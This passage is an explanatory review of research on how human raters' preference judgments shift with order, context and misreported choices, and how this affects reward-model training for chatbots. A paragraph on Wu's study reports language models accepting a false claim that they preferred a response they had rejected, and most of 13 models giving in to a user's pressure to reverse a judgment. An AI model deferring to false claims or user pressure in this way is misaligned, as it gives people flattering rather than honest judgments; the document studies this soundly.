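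The main formal rival is the belief-adjustment model, which the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published in 1992. In this model, people move their current opinion toward new evidence, either after each piece or once at the end. White and colleagues calculated in 2014 that the model predicted no effect of the first rating. In *The cost of asking*, White, Pothos and Jarrett (2020) applied the model differently and found that it could predict the effect.

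Researchers compared the belief-adjustment model with the quantum model on surveys of 868 employees at 84 organizations. Employees rated their business unit's strategy twice, once after rating the general state of their organization and once after only being asked to think about it. The measure of misfit, for which lower is better, summed to 201 across all employees for the belief-adjustment model and 214 for the quantum model. The surveys therefore give no reason to prefer the quantum model.

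They are also weak evidence that the effect exists outside the laboratory. White and colleagues could not choose positive and negative items in advance, so they sorted employees by whether they had rated strategy below or above the organization. The researchers then compared that same strategy rating with the other strategy rating each employee had given.

Random variation alone would produce the predicted pattern. Suppose an employee's opinion of both the organization and its strategy stays at 5, but their strategy ratings vary between 4 and 6. If they happen to rate strategy 4 after rating the organization, they fall into the first group, and their other strategy rating will probably be higher. In the first survey, all 240 employees together rated strategy 5.5 on average after rating the organization and 5.4 without rating it first. Sorting employees only by their rating of the organization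 would avoid the problem.

### A choice that lowers confidence

An earlier choice can also make a later judgment less extreme. In *Interference effects of choice on confidence*, Kvam, Pleskac and colleagues (2015) had people watch a cloud of moving dots and later state how confident they were that it was drifting left or right. On some trials they first had to choose a direction, and on others they only clicked a button. Their confidence was less extreme after a choice than after a click.

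In the usual classical model, evidence for "left" or "right" builds up in small random steps. The person chooses whichever side is ahead, and the process continues from the same point. By the law of total probability, later confidence averaged over both choices should be the same as if nobody had asked for a choice. In the quantum version, the evidence has no definite level until the person chooses, and the choice changes how it develops. Kvam and colleagues found that the quantum version fitted better. However, a classical model could also produce lower confidence if people briefly stop taking in evidence while they choose.

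The first judgment weakened the next one in the dot experiment but strengthened it in the advertisement experiment, so no single correction can work for all scores that follow a choice. The two results don't contradict each other, because participants judged the same thing twice in the dot experiment and two opposite things in the advertisement experiment.

### Reading evidence and judging it

In *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025) recruited 40 judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 defense attorneys and 40 people without legal training in Poland. Each participant read summaries of six real criminal cases, with the evidence divided into a part that pointed to guilt and a part that pointed to innocence.

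Everyone read both parts and then rated the suspect's guilt from 1 to 10. In three of the six cases, participants also gave a rating after the first part. The researchers varied which cases had this extra question and which part came first. Comparing final ratings with and without the extra question, for the same order of evidence, therefore separates the effect of judging the first part from the effect of merely reading it.

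The extra rating gave the second part more influence (p = .004). When exonerating evidence came last, people who had already rated the incriminating part gave lower final ratings of guilt than people who had not. When incriminating evidence came last, people who had already rated the exonerating part gave higher ones. Wojciechowski and colleagues do not report a standardized effect size, because their model contains several kinds of random variation. A rough calculation from their test statistics suggests that the extra rating moved the final rating by about half a point on the ten-point scale.

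The order of the evidence mattered more. Final guilt ratings were higher when the incriminating evidence came last, by about 1.9 points among laypeople, 1.3 among judges, 1.1 among prosecutors and 0.7 among attorneys. The groups did not differ significantly in either effect, but with 18 prosecutors and 22 attorneys, the study could have missed a sizable difference.

This result counts against the idea that people defend their first judgment to appear consistent, because the extra question made them easier to sway, not harder. Other explanations don't need quantum probability. Someone who has just rated guilt and is asked again may assume that the new evidence is supposed to change the answer. Hogarth and Einhorn had found a similar pattern decades earlier in a review of other studies, as White and colleagues mention. Later evidence had more weight in all 16 studies in which people judged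 after every piece of evidence, while earlier evidence had more weight in 19 of 27 studies with a single judgment at the end.

Wojciechowski and colleagues also tested whether the two effects have a common cause, which they would expect if both come from quantum-like thinking. Across the six cases, the order effect tended to be larger when the extra question had a larger effect (a correlation of .84). But they calculated both measures partly from the same final ratings, so chance variation in those ratings would push both up or down together. When they measured the order effect on all trials, the correlation was weaker and no longer significant.

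The lead researcher found the participants through his own network, and they worked through paper booklets unsupervised. A follow-up with 52 students in a classroom found the same effect of the extra rating, but it disappeared when the students judged the cases again three weeks later, and many of them remembered the cases. Asking more questions does not always give recent evidence more influence. Wojciechowski and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Yearsley and Pothos in which frequent judgments about a suspect made people less likely to abandon their initial belief.

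### Defending the response they rejected

People in these experiments knew what they had answered, but in *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether raters notice when a form misreports their choice. The method comes from a 2005 experiment on choice blindness, in which psychologists asked people to choose between two photographs of faces and then secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many explained in detail why they preferred the face they had been handed.

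Wu recruited 50 raters through Prolific and gave each of them 20 pairs of chatbot responses. After some choices, a new page showed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. On four trials per person, the page showed the response that the rater had rejected. Raters did not object in 182 of these 200 swapped trials (91%). The reasons they wrote fell into four groups.

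| What the rater wrote | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Said that this was not the response they had chosen | 18 | 9.0% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the response they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the swapped response | 42 | 21.0% |
| Gave vague praise that could fit either | 71 | 35.5% |

One pair of responses answered a question about why Lucifer is called the morning star. A rater chose the one that traced the name to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other response, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the rater praised it as specific and accurate.

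The 91% figure includes everyone who did not object, and some of them probably noticed the swap. Nine people who had never objected described it in a questionnaire afterwards. The 69 reasons that fitted the original choice may come from raters who wrote from memory and barely looked at the page. The clearest cases of choice blindness are the 42 in which raters defended the content of a response they had rejected. Language models sorted the reasons into groups, with some manual checking, so the boundary between the middle groups is approximate.

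The setting also made swaps easy to miss. The screen showed only one response, with no A or B label. Raters had little reason to suspect the site, and they had to write something to continue. Some pairs may also have been very similar, since the selection rule required only about a tenth of the text to differ. Professional raters who can see both responses throughout might catch far more swaps.

The experiment shows that a rater's plausible reason for a choice does not confirm that choice. It does not show that 91% of labels, or any other share, are unreliable. The site recorded each choice before it displayed the wrong response, so the swap did not make any preference labels wrong, and ordinary rating projects don't swap responses.

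These results fit the view that people construct many preferences while answering, because a rater with a strong, settled preference should notice when the opposite choice is presented as their own. Poor memory for two unfamiliar texts would also explain the results. They do not specifically support quantum probability. The projection model predicts that raters will always repeat their answer if nothing comes in between, so a rater who chose A should reject the claim that they chose B, unless rereading B first changes the belief vector.

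Other choice blindness studies have found lasting effects. In experiments Wu cites, people who accepted a swapped face preferred it in later choices, and secretly reversing people's answers on political issues shifted their voting intentions. Wu did not test whether raters' later choices changed.

### Training on reversed labels

Wu also measured how many wrong labels a reward model can tolerate. The training data were 160,800 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which people judged chatbot responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. Wu swapped the preferred and rejected responses in 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the comparisons. Wu then trained reward models based on two language models, DeBERTa with 86 million parameters and Gemma with 2 billion.

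The damage was clearer in the margin than in pairwise accuracy, so a developer who checked only accuracy could easily miss it. The margin is the average difference between the scores of the preferred and the rejected response on test pairs. Based on the fitted curves, it halved when 16% of labels were reversed for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma. Pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred response scored higher, fell by only 0.9 points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%.

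The Bradley-Terry formula explains most of this gap. Suppose raters prefer A to B 73% of the time, which makes A's score 1 point higher than B's. If 20% of the labels are reversed at random, A wins in .8 × .73 + .2 × .27, or 64%, of the records. The fitted difference falls to about 0.57, but A still scores higher. For close pairs, the formula predicts that reversing 25% of the labels will halve the difference. That percentage lies between Wu's two figures.

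Halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so a smaller margin is not harmful in itself, but it makes it easier for other influences to change the ranking. With 10% of the labels reversed, the model ranked 11% of test pairs differently from one trained on the original labels, though some of this may be ordinary variation between training runs. Many of these changes canceled out in the accuracy figure, because some corrected errors and others introduced them. With half of the labels reversed, the data contained no information about preferences, and the model tended to give longer responses higher scores.

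Wu then had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 responses to a prompt, and used the clean reward model to judge the picks. As more labels were reversed, the picks beat a random response by less, and at 50% they were no better than one. Yet every corrupted model gave its own picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew. The clean model was trained on the same dataset, so this test measures loss of agreement with that model, not loss of quality as users would judge it.

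Which labels are wrong also matters. Wu reversed 30% of the labels in two further ways, once on the pairs with the largest margins (the clear pairs) and once on those with the smallest (the close pairs). Reversing the close pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while reversing the clear pairs left it largely intact. The DeBERTa model disagreed with its clean-label version on 40% of test pairs when the close pairs were reversed and on 23% when the clear pairs were reversed.

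This finding is worrying because raters are most likely to be inconsistent about close pairs. It is also surprising, since under the Bradley-Terry formula a reversed label on a clear pair conflicts more with the correct scores and should shift them more. Wu argues that close pairs supply most of the learning signal, but that is true only when the labels are right. Other researchers should repeat the test on another dataset before developers rely on the result.

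Replacing people with AI judges did not remove the problem. Wu told 15 language models, all older than today's leading ones, that they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. When the conversation contained only the model's choice and not its reasons, four models accepted the false claim much more often, and DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. A separate test measured deference to the user, which is a different failure from losing track of a choice. Wu reported the model's choice correctly but said that the other response was much better and asked the model to reconsider. Half of the 13 models with valid data gave in at least 91% of the time.

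### Forms that ask for a choice, a reason and a score

When a form asks for a choice, then a reason and then a score for each response, the three answers are not independent evidence. Choosing may affect the score, and the reason may describe whatever is on the screen. None of these experiments measured how much scores of chatbot responses change after a choice. The advertisements were designed to be opposites, whereas two responses from the same model are often both decent, so the contrast may be smaller.

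A project could measure how choosing affects later scores by randomly assigning raters to three groups. The first would only score the two responses, the second would choose and then score, and the third would choose, write a reason and then score. If choosing exaggerates the contrast, the gap between the two scores will be larger in the second group than in the first. If writing a reason adds to the effect, the gap will be larger still in the third. Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, about the size of the effect for celebrities, would take roughly 175 raters per group, each judging one pair. If the gap differs between groups, developers can collect scores and choices from different people.

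While raters write their reasons, the form should keep both responses visible and mark the chosen one. Developers should store the text of the chosen response with the label, because a record of only "left" or "A" becomes wrong if the software mixes up the positions. Wu describes a scoring bug that caused similar errors in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of AI feedback. People found the bug only by inspecting the data months after release, and correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

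Written reasons can help catch this kind of error even when raters do not complain. In 87 of Wu's 200 swapped trials, the rater either objected or gave reasons that fitted the other response. A project could check a sample of reasons against both responses and count how often they fit only the rejected one. A sudden rise in that share would suggest a fault in the form or the database, but it would not show which labels are wrong.

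## Raters who contradict themselves: the PRISM and PluriHarms data

Raters sometimes contradict themselves even when nobody tampers with their answers. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that one rater had scored the same exchange, "Hello" answered by "Hi there! How can I help you today?", at 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. They argue that some ratings do not express a preference, and that developers should check for this before deciding how to combine ratings.

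Their evidence comes from two public datasets. PRISM, the source of the earlier comparison about South Africa's president, contains conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. Each opening message received up to four replies from different models (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). Participants scored every reply by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without seeing the numerical score. The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation, giving two replies to each new message, and participants scored those too.

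Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) built *PluriHarms* from requests to a chatbot, without replies. They had 100 people rate the same 150 requests from 0 (harmless) to 100 (maximum harm). They used a language model to write milder and more severe versions of existing requests, and deliberately selected many borderline ones.

### Counting contradictions

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar items that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart. They found this gap in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). Both counts include differences that are not contradictions.

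The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of requests, and the researchers treat only three as the same request in different words. In the other four, one request is worse, so raters should score the two differently. For example, one request is for a scene in which children torment a cat, and its partner adds the cat's injuries and decline. In about 106 of the 240 supposed contradictions, the rater scored the worse request more than 15 points higher, which the researchers count as correct.

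The three equivalent pairs are better evidence, and in them a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. The rate was 5% for two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, 22% for two about finding weaknesses in software, and 24% for two requests to tamper with a nuclear reactor. One person gave the reactor requests 100 and 0. The software questions are not quite equivalent, because one rules out exploiting the weaknesses and the other asks for "detailed steps". Nobody rated an identical request twice, so we don't know how much the scores would have varied with no change in wording.

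In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 pairs involved identical replies. In the rest, the rater may have liked one reply better. Ghafouri and colleagues then kept the 44 cases in which the same model had written both replies, and describe them as ratings of the same exchange on different occasions.

That description is doubtful for some of the 44. One participant gave scores of 63 and 85 to a reply to "I disagree. Anyone who leads an insurrection can't be a good person." After the opening message, PRISM showed two replies from one model together, and a model can easily produce the same text twice. The participant is unlikely to have typed the sentence in two conversations and got the same reply from the same model both times. They may have been scoring two identical replies on one screen, perhaps looking for a difference or moving only one slider. In four of the nine published examples, one score is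 exactly 50, the middle of the scale. The public dataset groups scores by message, so anyone could check how many cases this explains.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which 10 people compared pairs of AI replies and then compared the same pairs again three days later. They favored the same reply both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. They were consistent 74% of the time when they had first called one reply "much" better, and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly" better. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that people often change their minds about replies they rate as close in quality.

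### Four explanations for a contradiction

Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four categories. The best known is the non-attitude, an idea that comes from the political scientist Philip Converse. In 1964 he reported that on several political issues, people's answers to the same question, asked months apart, were almost unrelated. These people seem to have no stable opinion but answer anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

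| Category | What happens | Diagnostic | Proposed treatment | PRISM cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but must answer | Scores change when the same item returns later | Exclude or give less weight | 25 |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a judgment from whatever comes to mind | Scores change when the wording changes but the meaning does not | Improve the question and interpret with caution | 14 |
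| Measurement artifact | The rater misreads the task or doesn't pay attention | Scores depend on presentation order, or an obvious failure gets a high score | Fix the form or screen raters | 4 |
| Genuine preference | The rater holds a real view, which may still be unsettled | Scores are stable, fit the rater's related views and predict choices | Use for training | 1 |

The researchers could not run these diagnostics on the 44 PRISM cases because they had only the conflicting scores. Instead, they judged from the content whether a preference was plausible. They classified all 18 greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. One person gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classified this case as a constructed preference because the reply could seem either balanced or evasive. They classified a reply that merely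 repeated the user's message, with scores of 91 and 50, as an artifact.

Ghafouri and colleagues used content as one of their criteria for assigning categories, so the close link between content and category, which they take as support for their scheme, is largely a result of the scheme itself. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently, and that a non-attitude can look exactly like a very unstable constructed preference.

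Scores may reflect a preference even when the reply is only a greeting. A rater who uses the slider to rank the replies on the screen could give "Hi there!" a 100 when it appears with three clumsy replies and a 10 when it appears with three warmer ones. This would be a context effect, and excluding the scores would discard information about which greeting the rater liked best.

Raters who score consistently may still interpret the criteria differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean comforting, and both can pass every repeat test. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews and statistical comparisons between groups to find such differences.

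### What removing raters changes

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes such as self-harm and privacy. For each rater and each theme with at least five requests, they divided the variance of the rater's scores by the variance expected in random sets of the same size from the same rater. They called the result the inconsistency ratio. The more consistent raters, those with below-median ratios, gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other raters did. The researchers conclude that inconsistency tends toward permissive judgments, so it is not random error that averages out.

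This ratio does not measure self-contradiction. PluriHarms deliberately includes mild and severe requests, so a person who tells them apart gets a high ratio. Suppose two raters' scores each have an overall variance of 900 (a standard deviation of 30). The first rater scores five requests about self-harm at 80, 85, 90, 95 and 100, for a ratio of 0.07. The second scores them at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, for a ratio of 1.1, which the researchers would read as a sign of a weak or absent preference. Yet both raters might give the same scores if asked again. The second is less inclined to treat every question about self-harm as dangerous, which could also be why "inconsistent" raters look permissive.

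The ratio also depends more on the theme than on the rater, so a high ratio is a poor reason to remove a rater. Age, education, politics and personality barely predict it. In the researchers' statistical model, differences between themes account for about half of the variation that raters' traits leave unexplained, and differences between raters account for about 11%.

The reported effects of filtering are also smaller than they look. The 13.2 points are the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the raters, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points. The other headline figure, that filtering changes the majority harm label for 18.6% of requests, comes from a simulation in which five raters vote on each request. The label changed for 17 of the 150 requests (11%) when only the more consistent half could vote, and for 11 requests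 when only the less consistent half could. The 18.6% apparently adds these together. Choosing half of the raters at random would also change some borderline labels, but the researchers do not report how many. They leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

### Careless raters and divided ones

Filtering works well against carelessness. If attentive raters choose response A over B 73% of the time but a fifth of all raters click at random, A's share falls to 68%. Removing the random clickers brings it back to 73%.

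The same filter distorts the result when people have mixed views. Suppose 100 people compare a neutral reply to a political question with an opinionated one. Thirty always prefer the neutral reply and 20 always prefer the opinionated one. The other 50 are torn and choose the opinionated reply 70% of the time, depending on what they have just been thinking about. The opinionated reply wins by 55% to 45%. But the torn raters repeat their choice only 58% of the time, so a consistency check would remove them even though they did not answer carelessly. The neutral reply would then win by 60% to 40%.

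Easy comparisons help to distinguish raters who click at random from those who are torn. When one reply answers the question and the other merely repeats it, only the random clickers contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest using such clear cases to set the threshold for inconsistency. They also say that contradictions persist among people who handle unambiguous items well, but they give no figures.

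For routine projects, they recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person and 20 other items between an item and its repeat. They estimate that repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 project. Twenty repeats are enough to catch most raters who click at random, but not to rank the others. A rater whose true rate of self-agreement is 85% could easily score from 70% to 100%. Some raters will also repeat their answers from memory.

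Whether developers should exclude torn raters also depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles, which it calls extension, evidence and authority. If raters extend the developers' own judgment, it makes sense to drop those who misapply it. If their answers are evidence, an unsteady answer deserves less weight but should still count. If raters have the authority to decide how a system should behave, excluding torn raters denies them a say they are entitled to.

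### Three models of the same rater

Three models could explain why one person scored the same neutral reply about Kanye West at 87 and 54. In the first, the reply has a fixed value for this person, perhaps 70, and each rating differs from it by a random amount. In the second, which resembles the political scientist John Zaller's account of public opinion, the person holds several considerations and answers from whichever comes to mind. Thinking "it's balanced" leads to a high score, and thinking "it's evasive" leads to a low one. In the third, each answer changes the state of mind that produces the next, as in the projection model and some classical models of belief.

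Repeating the question cannot separate the first two. Suppose random error leads one rater to pick A 73% of the time, while another picks A whenever accuracy comes to mind first, which also happens 73% of the time. They will repeat their choices equally often. The three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* cannot separate them either. If people chose afresh each time, agreement rates of 74% and 59% would mean that they favored one reply with probabilities of about 85% and 71%, whatever the source of the variation.

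Ghafouri and colleagues accept that developers can reasonably train on such probabilities, since someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A. But they object that a standard model of error treats people with no preference the same way as people whose answers depend on the wording or the order.

If a rater's answers change in a pattern, the changes are less likely to be independent random errors. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, describes an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled each segment's role in the story. Months later, the expert divided the myths in much the same places and used much the same sequence of labels, but shifted by one step. This is one reader doing an unusual task, so it shows only that such patterns can occur.

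An experiment could separate all three models by randomly assigning people to one of three tasks before they rate the neutral reply:

- One group answers an unrelated question, such as how many paragraphs the reply has.
- Another group reads the question "Is this reply evasive?" but does not answer it.
- The last group reads the same question and answers it.

| Model | Reading the question, compared with the unrelated task | Answering the question, compared with reading it |
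|---|---|---|
| Random error around a fixed score | No change in ratings | No change |
| Sampling from several considerations | Ratings change | No further change |
| Belief state changed by each answer | Ratings may change | Ratings change further |

The most important comparison is between reading and answering, as it was in the advertisement experiments. Researchers should compare the whole spread of ratings as well as the average, because people who answer yes may move down as far as people who answer no move up, and these shifts could cancel out in the average. Both groups should have the same amount of time. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a 5-point difference between two averages would take about 390 people per group.

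If answering the question changed the ratings, that would support the third model, in either its quantum or classical form. Finding no difference would not rule out the model, because people who only read the question may have answered it silently.

### Making raters fit the model

Developers can also try to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* with a game in which a delivery van drives across a grid. The van earns 50 points for reaching its destination, loses 50 for hitting a sheep and usually loses a point or two per move. Participants learned the scoring and then chose between pairs of short paths.

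Two rules could describe their choices. Under the partial return rule, people prefer the path that has earned more points so far. Under the regret rule, they prefer the path that comes closer to the best possible driving. A path that picks up a coin while heading away from the destination may be preferred under the first rule but not the second.

The researchers tried three ways of making people follow one rule or the other. They displayed the relevant number beside each path, trained people to calculate it, or only reworded the question. The reworded question asked which path "has better immediate outcomes" (for partial return) or "reflects better decision-making" (for regret), instead of "Which path do you prefer?" The table shows the share of choices that matched each rule, without and with the intervention.

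| Intervention | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | 39 to 43 | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Training | 10 | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Rewording the question | 9 | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

Displaying the number had large effects, but developers can do this only if they already know the score they are trying to learn. The evidence for rewording is much weaker. The significance tests treat each person's 50 or so choices as independent, and with nine people per group, a few of them could produce a 10-point difference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also excluded people who misunderstood the game or were inattentive. In the first training experiment, this removed 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the group trained on regret, so the groups may not be comparable.

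A better fit does not make the answers truer. After training on partial return, participants were no longer asked which path they preferred but which had "the highest score so far", which is a matter of arithmetic. They rated their agreement with the rule at only 4.2 out of 7, against 6.3 in the group trained on regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aim to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves, but many in the partial-return group seem to have been applying a rule they only half accepted.

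Because the researchers knew the game's true scoring, they could check whether the answers taught a computer to drive well. The interventions helped in most comparisons. But when people were trained on partial return, their answers matched the rule much better, yet the computer learned less from them than from the control group's answers. The researchers attribute this at least partly to a shortage of pairs in which one path reached the destination early, and adding 50 such artificial comparisons improved the results.

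Chatbot developers have no true score to check ratings against. If they train raters to prefer the reply with more facts, the raters will contradict themselves less and the Bradley-Terry model will fit well, whether or not users want more facts. Such training is reasonable when developers want to measure the number of facts, but they should not present the result as a general human preference.

Most language model training compares single replies, for which the two rules hardly differ, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their methods to be most useful for tasks with many steps. In those tasks, the regret rule has its own problem, because it assumes that the system will act perfectly from then on. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) found that people's preferences depend on what they believe a system can do, and that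 simple interventions can change those beliefs. In their simulations, raters who assumed perfect behavior often gave less useful feedback.

Developers could test whether training makes raters' answers truer by using tasks whose outcomes can be checked later. Trained and untrained raters could compare two half-finished programs by an AI agent, and the agent could then finish both to show which one works. If training helps, the trained raters should pick the working program more often. If it only produces conformity, they will agree more with one another but predict no better than the untrained raters.

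## Fitting reward models to comparisons that shift with order and context

Developers can change a preference model to fit how raters answer, rather than training raters to follow the model, which changes their answers. Position effects are the easiest place to start because they add only one parameter to the model.

### What a position effect does to a score

Suppose response A's true score is 1 point higher than response B's, and raters add 0.5 to whichever response appears first. When A comes first, it leads by 1.5, and the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that raters will choose it 82% of the time. When A comes second, it leads by only 0.5, and the prediction falls to 62%. The score gap that developers estimate depends on how they collect and combine these choices.

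| Data and model | A's share of choices | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| A always first | 82% | 1.5 |
| A always second | 62% | 0.5 |
| Both orders equally often, pooled | 72% | 0.94 |
| Both orders, with an order term | 82% and 62% | 1 |

Pooling the two orders gives a score gap slightly below 1. The curve that turns score differences into probabilities flattens toward the top, so the bonus for coming first adds 9 percentage points to A's share when A is first but subtracts 11 when B is first. A larger bonus shrinks the pooled gap further, to 0.45 with a bonus of 2. In this comparison, A will still score higher than B as long as each response comes first equally often.

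Order bias does more harm when placement is uneven. If A and B are equally good but A comes first in 70% of comparisons, a bias toward the first response can make A win 55% of the time and give it an undeserved lead of 0.2 in fitted reward.

The order term is a single number b for the advantage of coming first:

P(first response chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(first) − r(second) + b))

In the example, the two orders imply gaps of 1.5 and 0.5. Their average is the true gap of 1, and half their difference is the bonus, b, of 0.5. Developers need b only while fitting the scores, because the reward model later scores one response at a time.

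### How large the effect is among human raters

Position effects among people who rate AI responses seem to be small. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) report that raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. With about 9,000 tasks, a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. If it were entirely a position effect, it would correspond to a bonus of about 0.13 for coming second. But the researchers note that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Raters also gave each response its own helpfulness score, and the second response scored higher in 39.3% of tasks, against 33.9% for the first. Either explanation could account for this too, because raters could see both responses when they scored them. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), with 40,476 comparisons, also found only a slight bias and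 offers the same two explanations.

Showing the same pair in both orders removes the doubt about stronger models. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of multilingual AI evaluation, repeated 10% of its pairs with the responses swapped, and human raters were consistent more than 90% of the time on average. Position therefore probably changed less than a tenth of the choices, and some of the inconsistency must be ordinary wavering.

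AI judges can be more sensitive to order. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested 12 language models as judges, showing them each pair in both orders. The models chose whichever option came first both times in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second both times in 4.2%. Position alone therefore seems to have determined about a fifth of the comparisons.

Sometimes the interface makes one position easier to choose. In *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed programmers two pieces of code, one above the other, and had them press Tab to accept the top one or Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one. They collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 users and placed the models at random, which protects the ranking from uneven placement. The Bradley-Terry formula in their main text has a strength for each model but no order term. An order term would be easy to add because they recorded which model was on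 top.

### Two kinds of position effect

An order term works perfectly only if everyone adds the same bonus for position. Suppose instead that a fifth of users accept the first response without reading the second, and the rest choose on merit. Users then choose response A 78% of the time when it comes first and 58% when it comes second, and a model with an order term estimates the reward gap between A and B as 0.82 instead of 1.

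*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) keeps only the Copilot Arena votes for the second completion, since users may accept the first with little comparison. This filter removes the bias completely if the only problem is that some users accept the first completion without reading both. The remaining votes then all come from people who chose on merit, so if A and B were each second equally often, A gets 73 votes for every 27 that B gets, which gives the correct gap of 1. But if every user adds a bonus of 0.5 to the first completion, the filter inflates the estimated gap to 1.23.

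The filter also leaves a dataset in which the second response is always the right answer. An AI judge that always picked the second response would get a perfect score, unless the evaluators swapped the order in some pairs.

Developers can tell which kind of position effect they have by comparing its size on close pairs with its size on pairs where one response is clearly better. If raters sometimes accept a response without reading it, swapping the order changes A's share by the same 20 points however good A is. A position bonus of 0.5 changes A's share by 24 points when the responses are equally good, but by only 5 points when A leads by 3.

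### Cycles from consistent raters

Even with an order term, the model gives each response one score, so it cannot represent a cycle of preferences. A group of raters can produce a cycle even when each rater is consistent. If three raters rank the responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, trace this observation back to Ramon Llull, who wrote about church elections in the thirteenth century. Classical probability fully describes such a group, so a majority cycle is not evidence for quantum probability.

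A single rater can produce the same cycle by changing criteria. Suppose the rater ranks three responses, from best to worst, as A, B, C for accuracy, B, C, A for tone and C, A, B for brevity, and uses each criterion a third of the time. Over many choices, A will beat B, B will beat C, and C will beat A, each about two-thirds of the time.

Fixed rankings cannot produce a much stronger cycle than this. No ranking can put A above B, B above C and C above A, so each ranking agrees with at most two of these three preferences. The three winning shares therefore cannot add up to more than 200%, however many raters or criteria are involved. If each preference held in 80% of comparisons, the total would be 240%, which no mixture of fixed rankings could explain.

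Even that result would not require quantum probability, because raters might judge each pair by a different criterion, as Raheja and Pochhi suggest.

### What Bradley-Terry fitting recovers

A developer can fit the Bradley-Terry model to preferences that form a cycle and still get scores. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that, with enough data, fitting finds the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the true ones, on average over the comparisons in the dataset. Pairs that raters compare more often therefore count for more. The paper measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is larger when the model's probabilities are worse at predicting results that follow the true ones.

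The scores can therefore depend on which pairs the developer chose to show. Take the three-rater cycle, in which each response beats the next 67% of the time. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the responses get equal scores, and the model predicts 50% for every pair. Now suppose that the raters' preferences stay the same, but 45% of the comparisons are between A and B, 45% are between B and C, and only 10% are between C and A. The best-fitting scores put A ahead of B by 0.37 and B ahead of C by the same amount. The model then predicts that A beats C 68% of the time, although C beats A 67% of the time.

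More data does not solve this problem. Pukdee and colleagues trained a small neural network on artificial preferences among 16 items. One version of the preferences followed the Bradley-Terry model, and another broke its assumptions but had the same best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores. With 131,072 comparisons, the network recovered those scores about equally well in both versions. Its predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the assumptions held and 6.6 points when they didn't.

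The paper also shows that the Bradley-Terry model fits exactly if the winning and losing responses to a prompt are statistically independent. Each response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio between its probability of appearing as a winner and its probability of appearing as a loser. A dataset in which people write the preferred response by editing the rejected one breaks this condition, so developers should be wary of Bradley-Terry scores from such data.

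A check of fit can miss a position effect. In the earlier example, A's pooled share is 72%, which the model can reproduce exactly with a gap of 0.94, even though the true gap is 1. Developers can see the problem only if they split the data by position.

The choice of comparisons also matters in real datasets. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback. Training on HH-RLHF gave 74.0% accuracy and training on SHP gave 78.4%, although the SHP model separated winners from losers by smaller margins. The researchers attribute the higher accuracy to SHP's better coverage of the kinds of comparison in the test. Another reward model supplied the test labels, so these figures measure agreement with that model, not with people.

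### Scoring responses by rotation

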